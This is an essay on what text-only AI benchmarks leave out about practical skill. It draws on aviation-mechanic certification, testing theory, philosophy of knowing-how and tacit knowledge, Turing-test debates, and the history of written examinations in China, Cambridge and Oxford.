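# Written tests and practical skill: what text-only AI benchmarks leave out

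## What written, oral and practical tests can measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks ask questions and score answers in text, as most school and professional examinations do. Long before language models existed, examiners were arguing about how much anyone can infer from such scores about practical, manual or spoken competence. Language models are AI systems trained to produce text, though many now also take in images or sound and operate software.

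A trainee aircraft mechanic may be able to explain how a spark plug fires, why the gap between its electrodes matters and how a dirty plug affects an engine, but be unable to take the plug out, clean it and put it back without damaging the thread. Another trainee may do that job well but be unable to explain why the gap matters. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants each mechanic to have both abilities. Its certification standards list "spark plug theory" as knowledge and "remove, clean, and install spark plug" as a skill.

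Applicants for an FAA mechanic certificate take written, oral and practical tests. The FAA's *Companion Guide to the Aviation Mechanic General, Airframe, and Powerplant Airman Certification* (2023) describes three written papers, with 60 multiple-choice questions on general topics, 100 on the airframe and 100 on the engine. Applicants have two hours for each paper and need 70 percent to pass. *Skill requirements*, a rule in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires every applicant to pass the oral and practical tests as well. In the oral test, the examiner asks mainly about topics the applicant got wrong on the written test, and the applicant may not look anything up. In the practical test, the examiner supplies tools, equipment and manuals, tests one applicant at a time and personally watches every project. The FAA calls its written tests effective but adds that they "can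 only sample the vast amount of knowledge" a mechanic needs.

In a written test, the examinee usually answers in text or chooses among printed options, on paper or on a screen. In an oral examination, an examiner asks questions aloud and can follow up on the answers. The FAA's oral examination is fairly rigid because software generates the questions, while an examiner with more freedom can keep asking "why?" until the applicant can no longer explain. In a practical test, also called a "hands-on test" or "work-sample test", the examinee performs the task and the examiner scores the performance. Not every trade uses all three. ASE's *Work Experience Requirements* for US car mechanics combine a test with one to three years of relevant work for a repair technician, so the evidence of manual skill comes from employment history.

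### What a score is evidence for

Testers call the ability they want to measure the construct, to distinguish it from the score. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. For example, a high score on 100 questions about engines may be good evidence that an applicant understands ignition but poor evidence that the applicant can fix an engine.

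In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI, treating a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric counts the answers that exactly match the key. Researchers still have to argue that matching answers are evidence of reasoning. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) complains that AI researchers often skip that argument and report benchmark results as though they were the capabilities themselves.

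Suppose a college tests engine repair on paper, with questions on the names of parts, the order of steps and the likely causes of a misfire. Applicants never use a wrench, so the test can't show who overtightens bolts. Messick calls this fault construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test omits part of the ability it is meant to measure. If the questions are also long and full of uncommon words, applicants with large vocabularies will gain marks that have nothing to do with engines. This is contamination, which Messick calls "construct-irrelevant variance". *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a National Research Council study of job testing in the US armed forces, describes both faults in almost this form. Training grades there came largely from written tests, which may depend on verbal ability more than the job does and may leave out the handling of equipment.

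In its wider sense, contamination is any influence on a test score from outside the construct. It can lower a score, as when a good mechanic who reads slowly loses marks on a wordy paper, or raise it, as when an applicant has met the question before or spots a clue in the layout of the options. AI researchers usually use the word only for cases where a model has seen the test questions during training, and Kearns uses it that way.

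What lies outside the construct depends on what the job requires. Messick notes that if the work requires reading, reading skill belongs in a score that predicts the work. Aircraft mechanics must be able to read English, and in the practical test they have to find and apply the right reference material. A question that requires them to read a maintenance manual closely therefore measures part of their trade, unlike one that depends on knowing a rare synonym.

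Practical tests have the same two faults. The National Research Council warns that a hands-on test may cover only a small or unrepresentative share of the job's tasks, and that an examiner's rating may reflect the examinee's race, gender or appearance.

The faults of written tests probably compound each other when the test-taker is a language model. Its developers trained it to produce text, so a test that rewards fluent wording is likely to overstate its skill, and a test without tools omits the part of the job that training on text prepares it for least. But written tests can also understate a model's skill. Bean and colleagues point out that many benchmarks demand a strict output format, which can itself be hard for a model, so it may lose marks on questions it could otherwise answer.

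### Miller's pyramid

Medical schools have a standard scheme for sorting tests by how close they are to the work. Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, proposed a pyramid of four levels: knows, knows how, shows how and does. Miller thought schools tested students' knowledge too much and their conduct in a real consultation too little. The table lists the levels, with the spark plug added as an illustration.

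| Level | What the examinee does | Usual tests | With a spark plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Recalls facts | Multiple-choice questions, oral questions | Says what the gap is for |
| Knows how | Applies facts to a case | Essays, problem-solving exercises, harder multiple-choice questions, oral examinations | Works out from a described misfire which plug to suspect |
| Shows how | Performs under test conditions | Simulations, OSCEs, other practical tests | Removes, cleans and refits the plug while an examiner watches |
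| Does | Performs in ordinary work | Audits of records, routine or covert observation | Does the same on a working day, with no examiner there |

Most of these placements follow *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019). Memorial University's *Summative Assessment Procedure for Phase 4 Courses* puts oral examinations at the two lower levels, with multiple-choice questions, presumably because the student is talking about a patient rather than treating one. Miller's label "knows how" can mislead because it covers reasoning about a case on paper, whereas philosophers who contrast knowing how with knowing that usually use "knowing how" to mean being able to do something.

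The best-known test at the "shows how" level is the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Students move through timed stations and perform a clinical task at each, such as taking a history or examining a patient, often with an actor playing the patient. An examiner watches and marks each performance against a standard checklist.

*The Relation Between Students' Theoretical Knowledge and Practical Skills in Endodontics* (Haupt and Kanzow, 2023) describes a course at Göttingen in which dental students are tested on both theoretical knowledge and practical skills. The knowledge test is an electronic examination of 30 questions, some of them on root canals, with 90 seconds allowed for each. In the practical test, students have two and a half hours to perform a root-canal treatment on an extracted human tooth mounted in a dummy head. A specialist rates five steps of the treatment,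 from opening the tooth to cleaning the cavity at the end.

In a practical test such as an OSCE, however, the examiner sees which questions a student asks and which diagnosis the student reaches, but has to guess at the reasoning in between. Witheridge and colleagues think this makes the OSCE a poor test of diagnostic reasoning. They suggest having students explain their thinking before and after the consultation, which in effect adds an oral component to the practical test.

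*Work based assessment* (Norcini, 2003) takes "does", the top level of the pyramid, to mean a doctor's normal practice. Observation therefore has to be routine or covert, because doctors who know they are being tested are only at "shows how". By this standard, the FAA's practical test also stops at "shows how", even though it uses real tools and a real examiner. Norcini cautions that it was sensible to assume that observing actual practice gives a better picture of routine performance than a test does, but that nobody had proved it when he wrote.

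*Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical benchmark of 5,000 samples on five levels adapted from Miller's pyramid. It matches comprehensive diagnosis to "shows how", and diagnostic conversations and writing discharge summaries to "does". These placements are too high on Miller's scale. A model that diagnoses from a file is given physical signs that someone else found by examining the patient, so its task is the paper reasoning of "knows how". A discharge summary written for a test set belongs at "shows how" at best, because it isn't used in a patient's care. Peng and colleagues present their scheme as an extension of the pyramid, which is legitimate, but a reader who sees "does" beside a benchmark score could easily mistake it for a record of clinical work.

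### Reading a correlation

Practical tests are expensive, so institutions look for a surrogate, meaning a cheaper measure to use instead. To find out whether a written test can serve as a surrogate, researchers give the same people both tests and calculate the correlation between the scores, as the US military did in its job-performance project. The correlation, written r, measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to 1. At 1 the scores lie on a rising straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and at -1 they lie on a falling straight line.

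The National Research Council gives an invented example of 400 people who each have a test score and a job performance rating. The score can stand for the result of a written test, and the rating for the result of a practical one.

| Written score | Unacceptable work | Adequate work | Above-average work | Superior work | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 40 | 11 | 2 | 100 |
| Middle | 16 | 144 | 24 | 16 | 200 |
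| High | 2 | 53 | 30 | 15 | 100 |
| Everyone | 65 | 237 | 65 | 33 | 400 |

The correlation in this table is .40, which the National Research Council says would not be unusual in practice. An employer who hired only people with high written scores would do well, because 2 of those 100 people perform unacceptably, compared with 47 of the 100 with low scores. But the employer would also turn away 13 low scorers who are above average or better at the work, and 55 of the high scorers would be no better than adequate. A test with a correlation of .40 can therefore be quite useful for screening a large group but still predict any one person's performance poorly.

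A correlation between two tests measures only how differences on one go with differences on the other, not how well people performed on either. If everyone's practical score dropped by the same amount, the correlation would not change, even if the whole group could no longer do the job.

More important for AI, a correlation between written and practical scores may not hold outside the group in which it was measured. Aircraft mechanics who qualify through work rather than through a school need at least 18 months of practical experience for a single rating, according to the FAA's *Aircraft Mechanic Oral, Practical, & Written Tests* (2022). If written and practical scores agreed closely among these mechanics, the written score might work as a surrogate for practical skill partly because everyone in the sample had handled tools. A language model can earn the same written score without that experience,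 so the human correlation doesn't show whether the model has the rest of the skill. Finding out would require giving models both written and practical tests.

### How a text answer can relate to a skill

How much a written test omits depends on what the text is for. Sometimes the text is the work itself. A lawyer who drafts a contract has produced what the client pays for, so a test that asks for a contract is also a practical test. It may leave out the client who changes her mind halfway through, but it includes the central task. Bean and colleagues give an example from computing, in which a model writes a database query in response to a plain-language request. An examiner can run the query to see whether it works. Even a mechanic's trade includes some work of this kind, since the FAA counts inspecting an engine's records among the skills.

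In other cases the text only describes the work. Someone who has never held a needle may write a fully correct answer to "How do you suture a wound?" The FAA accepts descriptions in a few places where one might expect a demonstration. For example, an item on its list of skills asks the applicant to "locate and explain the procedure for trimming a turbine engine". This tests whether the mechanic can find and understand the procedure, but not whether they can carry it out.

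A text can also be an instruction that someone else carries out. A novice can follow the same written description of suturing to close a wound, and an examiner can score the closed wound. The score depends on both the writer and the reader. A surgeon may succeed with a vague instruction by filling the gaps from experience, while a beginner may fail with a precise one by misreading a term or not noticing that a stitch is too tight. A specialist who marks the text as an answer, without watching anyone use it, can easily miss both outcomes.

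These distinctions matter because practical competence in an AI model can mean several things. One is operating a machine, when software turns the model's output into a robot's movements or a laboratory instrument's settings. This calls for a practical test, scored on what the machine did. Another is conversing in real time, where the model has to understand speech over background noise, answer without an awkward pause and cope with interruptions. A typed exchange doesn't test any of these conversational skills, even if the model's answers are excellent.

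Practical skill in a model can also mean guiding a person through physical work. A model in that role doesn't need hands, so the objection that it has never held a wrench is much weaker. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than other people do without it. Measuring uplift requires human participants, a task they can get wrong and a comparison group that works without the model.

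## Philosophical arguments about saying and doing

Someone who can explain how to clean a spark plug may still be unable to clean one, and philosophers disagree about why. One view is that the trainee lacks a few facts, and a longer written test would reveal the gap. Another is that no number of facts amounts to the skill, so someone could get full marks on the longest test and still damage the thread. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, held the second view, and most of the modern debate starts from his work.

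### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked a doctrine that he thought most philosophers took for granted. It holds that people act intelligently only when they first consider a proposition, such as a rule or a maxim, and then act on it. Ryle called its supporters intellectualists. His main argument against them is a regress:

1. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers the right rule, and does so intelligently.
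2. Considering a rule is itself an act, and people can do it well or badly. They may think of the wrong rule, or of the right one too late.
3. To consider the rule intelligently, then, the agent must first consider some further rule about which rules to consider.
4. That act of considering needs another before it, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. But people do, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

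Ryle compares this to borrowing, which would be impossible if nobody had any money. He repeated the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and philosophers still dispute exactly how to reconstruct it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Knowledge How*.

Another regress arises between thinking of a rule and acting on it. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns to recite them all but may still play badly, because the right maxim doesn't occur to him at the right moment or because he can't see how it fits the position. Telling him how to apply the maxim only gives him another instruction that he has to know how to apply.

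Ryle uses a puzzle from Lewis Carroll to argue that reasoning also takes more than knowing facts. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise that if the others are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts and recites this premise but still can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher could go on adding premises forever without helping, because the pupil doesn't know how to infer a conclusion from them.

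On Ryle's view, written tests can measure skill as well as knowledge of facts, because he counts mathematics, philosophy and literary style as branches of knowing how. An exam that sets an unfamiliar proof is therefore a practical test of proving things, even though the candidate only writes. Ryle also describes someone who can recite a list of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley, but can't use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village near Henley. This person has the "museum-possession" of a fact but lacks its "workshop-possession". An examiner can distinguish the two with a decent written question, because the candidate can work out a distance on paper. Skills such as cooking an omelette can't be exercised on paper, so a written question can't test them in this way.

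Ryle also says that a man might know the general truths about cooking or driving well enough to teach them and still be a clumsy cook or driver. He thinks good advice takes skills of its own, which are the abilities to abstract, to express and to impress. If he is right, a language model that guides repairs well may still be poor at controlling a machine that does them.

### The intellectualist reply

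Ryle's view was close to orthodoxy for half a century. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. Part of their case is grammatical. "She knows how to ride" has the same form as "she knows where to park", and someone who knows where to park knows a fact that answers a question. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, similarly describes the intellectualist view of knowing how as knowing a true answer to the question of how one could do the thing oneself.

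Stanley and Williamson think the regress needs two assumptions that are never true together. The first is that whenever people do something, they use knowledge of how to do it. This holds only for things they do on purpose, since people digest food without knowing how to digest. The second is that whenever people use a fact, they first consider it. But a man leaving a room uses the fact that the doorknob turns without deliberately considering it. If using a fact requires no deliberate act, it requires no earlier knowledge, and the regress does not start.

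They also deny that knowing how is an ability. They argue that a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play, and that a ski instructor may know how to perform a stunt she can't do herself.

Noë's *Against intellectualism* (2005) replied that they had given no reason to take the proposal seriously. Defenders of Ryle can say that the pianist keeps her ability and has lost only the means to exercise it, like a swimmer in a desert. They have also restated the regress argument so that it doesn't depend on deliberately considering facts. Even if a person is guided by facts without thinking about them, she has to apply the relevant fact at the right moment, and can do that well or badly. Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the gradability argument, is that knowing how comes in degrees. One woman may know how to swim better than another, but neither knows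 better than the other that Paris is in France.

Intellectualists have answered with cases in which someone can reliably do something without knowing how to do it. Carter and Czarnecki examine this strategy in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*. In a well-known example, a novice skater has quite the wrong idea of how to do a jump, but a quirk of her nervous system makes her land it every time. Intellectualists argue that she can do the jump but doesn't know how.

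Stanley and Williamson's reply to Ryle supports written tests less than one might expect. They have to explain why a beginner can watch a cyclist, learn that this is a way for her to ride, and still fall off. They say that she must grasp the fact in a practical way, and writing down the correct sentence doesn't show that an examinee grasps it that way. They could agree with Ryle that a chess player who merely recites maxims doesn't know how to play well. The two sides disagree about whether he lacks knowledge of a fact. Someone hiring a pianist can leave that question open, because an audition is meant to measure the ability to play, whatever "knowing how" means.

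### Tacit knowledge

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a face among thousands but can't say how they do it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a skilled person uses but cannot fully put into words.

Polanyi's earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) contains his example of the bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, and the curve holds the bicycle up. For a rider leaning at angle θ and travelling at speed v, the forces balance when the curve has radius r such that

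tan θ = v² / (g r),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The sharpness of the curve, 1/r, therefore has to equal g tan θ / v². At twice the speed, the same lean calls for a curve only a quarter as sharp. Cyclists obey this rule without having heard of it, and a physicist who can derive it may still fall off.

The bicycle example doesn't explain why such knowledge stays unspoken. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, distinguishes three reasons. One is that nobody has written the knowledge down, or that those who have it haven't noticed that it matters. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, and *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) illustrates it with an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built the laser from circuit diagrams naturally put its heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and their lasers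 didn't work. Groups with a working laser had mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode, which kept the connecting lead short and its inductance low. Newcomers to those groups copied the arrangement, so it could spread without anyone understanding inductance. The reason appeared in print only later.

Balancing on a bicycle is somatic tacit knowledge, which depends on the limits of the human body and brain. A rule for balancing exists, but no rider can calculate fast enough to use it. Collins has imagined cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly and a rider might be able to steer by the rule. A computer may be fast enough to use it on Earth, so knowledge that is somatic for people need not be an obstacle for a robot.

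Riding in traffic also takes what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. A cyclist has to judge what a driver's glance means and which traffic rules local people break. These customs belong to a group and change with it, and Collins thinks people can learn them only by living in the group.

An examiner can test relational knowledge once it is in print, for instance by asking why the lead must be short. Before then, the examiner probably wouldn't know to ask. An examiner can always ask for the rule for balancing, but a correct answer is no evidence that the candidate can ride.

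### Talking physics without doing it

Collins spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding stars and black holes give off. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) says that he could discuss the science over lunch and do "a pretty good job of it", but could not do a calculation, contribute to papers or help build the apparatus. He had what he calls interactional expertise, the ability to talk as a specialist does, but lacked contributory expertise, the ability to do the specialist's work.

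Collins and his colleague Robert Evans placed these at the top of a ranking. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) list the lower levels. The lowest is "beer-mat knowledge", such as knowing how a bishop moves without being a chess player. Popular understanding comes next, followed by primary source knowledge, which people get from reading a field's own literature. Someone who has read the papers may still not know which of them matter, and on this account they can learn that only by talking with the specialists.

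Collins and Evans devised a test for the claim that talk is enough. According to *Expertise revisited I* (2016), they first tested colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, and then Collins himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine more specialists read the paired answers, knowing that Collins had written one set. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

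In 2015, after some years of less contact with the field, Collins repeated the test with eight new questions and more people. Markers gave each answer one to four points, so totals could range from 8 to 32.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
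| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists scored Collins two points below their colleagues and six above the astronomers, who worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. One of the astronomers had drawn on seminars, papers read for review committees and popular magazine articles to answer the questions. The social scientists with no connection to the field gave everyone similar marks, so their marking did little to distinguish experts from non-experts.

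Collins also found that his knowledge had become outdated. When asked why one would build a detector underground, he said the main reason was changes in air density caused by wind, and he thought the physicists had got it wrong. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but the physicists had since come to see tiny seismic ripples in the ground as the serious problem.

This small experiment tested one unusual man, who also organised it, and failing to tell two people apart on seven questions is weak evidence that they know the same things. The 2015 questions also helped him, because they asked for explanations and none required a worked calculation, which by his own account he couldn't have done. The examiner couldn't follow up on shaky answers either. Even so, specialists marked a man who couldn't build or calculate almost as highly as they marked each other, which counts against inferring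 practical skill from expert-sounding text.

Collins thinks interactional expertise is enough for reasonable technical judgements, and points out that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects often rely on it. So a text test may measure something useful even where it doesn't measure the ability to do the work.

### Collins on language models

Collins believes that people can learn a trade's way of thinking from its talk, but he is less hopeful about language models. When he writes in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) that "language contains practice", he means spoken language, learned in company. Children first learn to talk, and to tell truth from falsehood, in small groups of people they trust, and meet written language later, at school, whereas a model's training starts with written material. Collins allows that future models might handle speech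 and recognise objects well enough to get something equivalent to a childhood.

Collins and Thorne apply the same argument to science. New knowledge starts as talk in closed groups of experts, and some of it reaches print only later, if at all. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer in his field who had lost his colleagues' trust, published a paper that looked respectable. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. Nineteen years later it still passed a preprint server's automatic screening. Physicists had ignored the paper because of what they knew about Weber, which someone reading only the paper could not learn. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach similar judgements from patterns in the written record, and that developers could add speech to the training data, but they doubt that this speech would come from the closed groups where experts talk.

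Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, ran a rough test of this. They told a panel of models that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10, and asked for a journal article about it. The finding is impossible because a neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and because a system with a black hole that heavy gives off waves at frequencies too low for LIGO's search. Only one or two models flagged the neutron star's mass, and none flagged the frequency.

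These results fit Collins's theory, but other explanations fit them too. The prompt asked the models to write up a finding, not to check it, so a model might have accepted a premise it would have rejected if asked directly. Collins and colleagues don't report giving the same prompt to physicists or well-read outsiders. Physicists also do publish facts like these two, so the failures may have little to do with a lack of exposure to physicists' conversation. A better test of the theory would use something that all specialists know and none has written down, though publishing the test would spoil it by putting that knowledge in writing.

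### Turing's typed test

Collins took the idea of an imitation game from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?" with something more definite. In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to work out which is which. Turing then asks what happens when a machine takes the man's part. The machine does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

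Turing chose typed communication because, he says, it draws "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

Turing used typed answers to prevent what testing specialists call contamination, the influence of irrelevant traits on a result. He wanted to test thinking, and a player's skin or voice would have influenced the verdict for no good reason. He believed that leaving out the body would remove little evidence about thinking. In a test of whether someone can repair an engine, however, typed answers leave out most of what the examiner needs to see. Using them in a benchmark as evidence of practical competence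 applies Turing's format to a purpose he excluded.

Most benchmarks also leave out the questioning in Turing's design. A brain surgeon, Geoffrey Jefferson, had objected that a machine might produce a sonnet without meaning anything by it. Turing replied that examiners already use an oral examination, the viva voce, to find out whether someone understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line, and the candidate says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day. Each question depends on the answer before it, so a candidate who has only memorised a commentary will soon be unable to answer. A fixed list of questions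 doesn't allow this kind of follow-up, which is a reason to test AI models by live questioning as well.

### The Total Turing Test and the case for typing

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought Turing had left out too much, because people also recognise, handle and describe real objects. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must do everything real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that people can't distinguish from how a real person does it. The robot needn't look human.

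Harnad was asking whether a machine has a mind, and part of his case rests on John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagines sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the symbols. His replies would satisfy a Chinese pen-pal, but he wouldn't understand a word. Harnad thinks this defeats the typed test but not the robotic one, because following rules about symbols isn't enough to see or pick up an object.

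Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass the typed test without a robot's capacities. He argued that words need some contact with things to get their meaning. Without it, a machine would be like someone who tries to learn a language from its dictionary alone and only goes from one unknown word to the next. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects forever without having encountered any. If he was right, typed conversation would be a good surrogate for a practical test, because only a machine that could deal with objects would talk well about them. Language models have weakened that inference, since they converse at length about tools and engines after training largely on text. But Harnad's standard was a lifetime of conversation, and they may yet fall short of it.

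Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, defended the typed test and found Harnad's reasons for the robotic upgrade unconvincing. Collins describes Madeleine, a woman severely disabled from birth who became entirely fluent through conversation. A practical test that required her to handle tools would have missed what she understood.

Robert French goes furthest, arguing in *Peeking behind the screen* that only something with a human body and a human life behind it could pass a rigorous typed test, because a clever interrogator can ask questions that depend on bodily experience. French saw this as a flaw that makes the test too hard to be a useful measure of machine intelligence, but it is also the best argument for typed tests. An examiner using French's approach might ask a mechanic how a bolt feels in the last quarter-turn before the thread strips, and then keep asking about details that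 only someone who has stripped one would know.

The argument depends on a patient examiner who asks good questions, but the questions in a fixed benchmark can't be extended or adapted to the answers. It also depends on the answers not having been written down. Mechanics do write about stripped threads, and a model trained on their writing may give a convincing account. Collins learned to discuss physicists' work competently by listening to them, without touching a detector.

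### How large is the gap?

Ryle's argument requires only that his chess player be possible, not that such players be common. But how common such people are matters a great deal to a college that wants to use a written paper in place of a bench test. The proportion probably varies from trade to trade. Few people may be good at only the talk or only the work in trades where apprentices learn both together, but there may be many in trades where anyone can pick up the talk from books.

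Collins's experiment measured only how well he could talk about the subject, because nobody scored his practical work. Measuring the gap between talk and practical skill in a given trade requires results from people who have taken both a written and a practical test.

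## The historical record of written examinations replacing oral and practical ones

Universities and licensing boards began replacing oral and practical tests with written ones long before anyone had results of that kind. Most made the change because they had more candidates than their examiners could see, or examiners who favoured their friends or couldn't agree with each other. Written papers helped with each of these problems.

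### Imperial China

From about 600 until 1905, Chinese governments chose many of their officials by written examination. Candidates wrote essays on the Confucian classics, which in later centuries had to follow a rigid pattern of parallel sections called the "eight-legged essay". At various times the examinations also included policy questions and mock legal judgments. A successful candidate might then run a county, where he collected taxes, heard lawsuits and organised flood defences, without having shown an examiner that he could do any of these things.

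The great advantage of essays was that officials could mark them blind, whereas an examiner watching a candidate hear a lawsuit would see who he was. *The Route to the USMLE* (Wainer, 2014) describes how officials concealed candidates' names and sometimes had a scribe copy out the answers to disguise the handwriting. Two examiners often read each script independently, and a third settled their differences. Wainer is less reliable on how the system began. He dates it, perhaps not quite seriously, to a particular day in 1985 BCE, centuries before the earliest surviving Chinese writing, and says that the tests covered archery, arithmetic, horsemanship, music, writing and ceremony. These are the "six arts" of Confucian tradition, and there is better evidence that they were an educational ideal than that they were an examination.

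Army officers had their own examination, which the Empress Wu founded in 702. Under the last dynasty, the Qing, candidates shot arrows on foot and from a galloping horse, drew heavy bows and lifted stones. Those who did well enough went on to a written paper on strategy and the military classics. In 1807 the government reduced this paper to writing out a short passage from memory. The practical tests stayed demanding but went out of date. They were still a sound test of archery, but they gave very little evidence of whether a man could command riflemen. The court abolished the whole examination in 1901.

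The scholar Yan Yuan (1635–1704) argued against book learning. In his *Preservation of Learning*, he says that studying a lute score is not learning to play the lute. He also imagines a man who reads thousands of medical books and looks down on taking pulses and preparing medicines as coarse work. Everyone hails this man as a great physician while the sick go on dying. Yan, who practised medicine himself, wanted students to learn archery, mathematics, music and ceremony by doing them. Ryle made much the same argument nearly three centuries later. Neither counted cases, and Yan's comparison doesn't show how many officials with good essays governed badly, or whether another method, most likely patronage, would have found better ones.

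European universities adopted written examinations much later. According to Wainer, Bologna began examining students in 1219 and the Sorbonne in 1257, both only orally, and the Jesuits published rules for written examinations in 1599. The last of the eleven rules concerns an oral examination, so the Jesuits evidently used both kinds.

### Cambridge and Oxford

In the early eighteenth century, a Cambridge student earned his degree by arguing in public in Latin. Vukutu's *The Mathematical Tripos at Cambridge* describes these disputations by quoting *Masters of Theory* (2003), Andrew Warwick's history of mathematics at the university. The student read out an essay he had written, then three opponents attacked its claims one after another, and he had to answer each. A moderator presided, usually asked questions of his own, and could prolong the debate until he was sure of his verdict. The only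 record of the debate was what those present remembered.

Written papers gradually replaced this system, according to Musgrave's summary of a 2001 article by the historian Christopher Stray. In the 1770s Cambridge examiners dictated questions and students wrote down their answers, and from the 1790s the strongest candidates received printed papers. Examiners still used oral questions for a while to separate candidates whose written work was close, but they had mostly stopped by the late 1820s because of the risk of subjective judgement.

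Stray gives several reasons. Mathematics had become central at Cambridge, and algebra is easier to write than to speak. The university also wanted to rank its students precisely, from the Senior Wrangler at the top of the honours list to the holder of the Wooden Spoon at the bottom, which was far easier if everyone answered the same questions. Senior officers of the university had also been able to award honours to candidates they liked, and reformers disliked this favouritism. Warwick adds that more than one examiner could mark a written script, and they could reread it if they disagreed.

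The change also made the mathematics examination a more direct test of mathematics. Ryle's view of mathematics implies that someone who solves an unfamiliar problem on paper is exercising the skill itself. Cambridge examiners even gave more than full marks for a solution more elegant than the standard one. The disputation, by contrast, rewarded good Latin, confidence, quick wits and the ability to reverse an opponent's advantage. Warwick points out that Georgian Cambridge considered these qualities relevant, though most would now be seen as contaminating a test of mathematics. The university was educating future bishops, judges and statesmen, and considered timidity a defect in them. What the examination was meant to measure also changed, because the university came to care less about a student's public bearing and more about his mathematics.

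Even in mathematics, written examinations left out some skills that oral disputations had tested. A student who disputed on Newton's *Principia* had to defend its claims against plausible objections and find the fallacy in each. In a written paper, he either reproduced Newton's propositions or assumed they were true and used them to solve a problem. Warwick thinks the teaching of physical theory became far more dogmatic as a result. He also notes that students taking the problem papers didn't have to analyse unfamiliar phenomena or invent methods, only recognise a well-posed problem and apply techniques they knew. Most AI benchmarks in mathematics and physics share this limitation, because their problems are already well posed.

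Oxford kept its oral examinations longer. Gage's *Undergraduate algebra in nineteenth-century Oxford* (2017) describes the eighteenth-century version as cursory, with almost no failures. A reform in 1800 kept the oral but made it serious, and the failure rate rose from under 5 percent to about 20 percent after 1810. Both examiners and students reportedly collapsed from the strain. Musgrave writes that in 1810 William Hamilton, later a well-known philosopher, offered a long list of books and answered questions on them for twelve hours over two days in front of a large audience.

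Oral examiners couldn't keep up as the number of candidates grew. At Oxford it rose from 188 in 1810 to 404 in 1827, while the number of examiners stayed the same, and they eventually fell half a year behind. Gage traces the written examination to the questions that examiners set to occupy candidates while they waited for their oral. The written work increased as more candidates waited, and in 1828 Oxford set its first printed mathematics papers. It kept the oral, or viva, for the test on religion that every candidate had to take until 1864. In divinity the viva lasted into the twentieth century, by which time examiners might hold 80 in a day.

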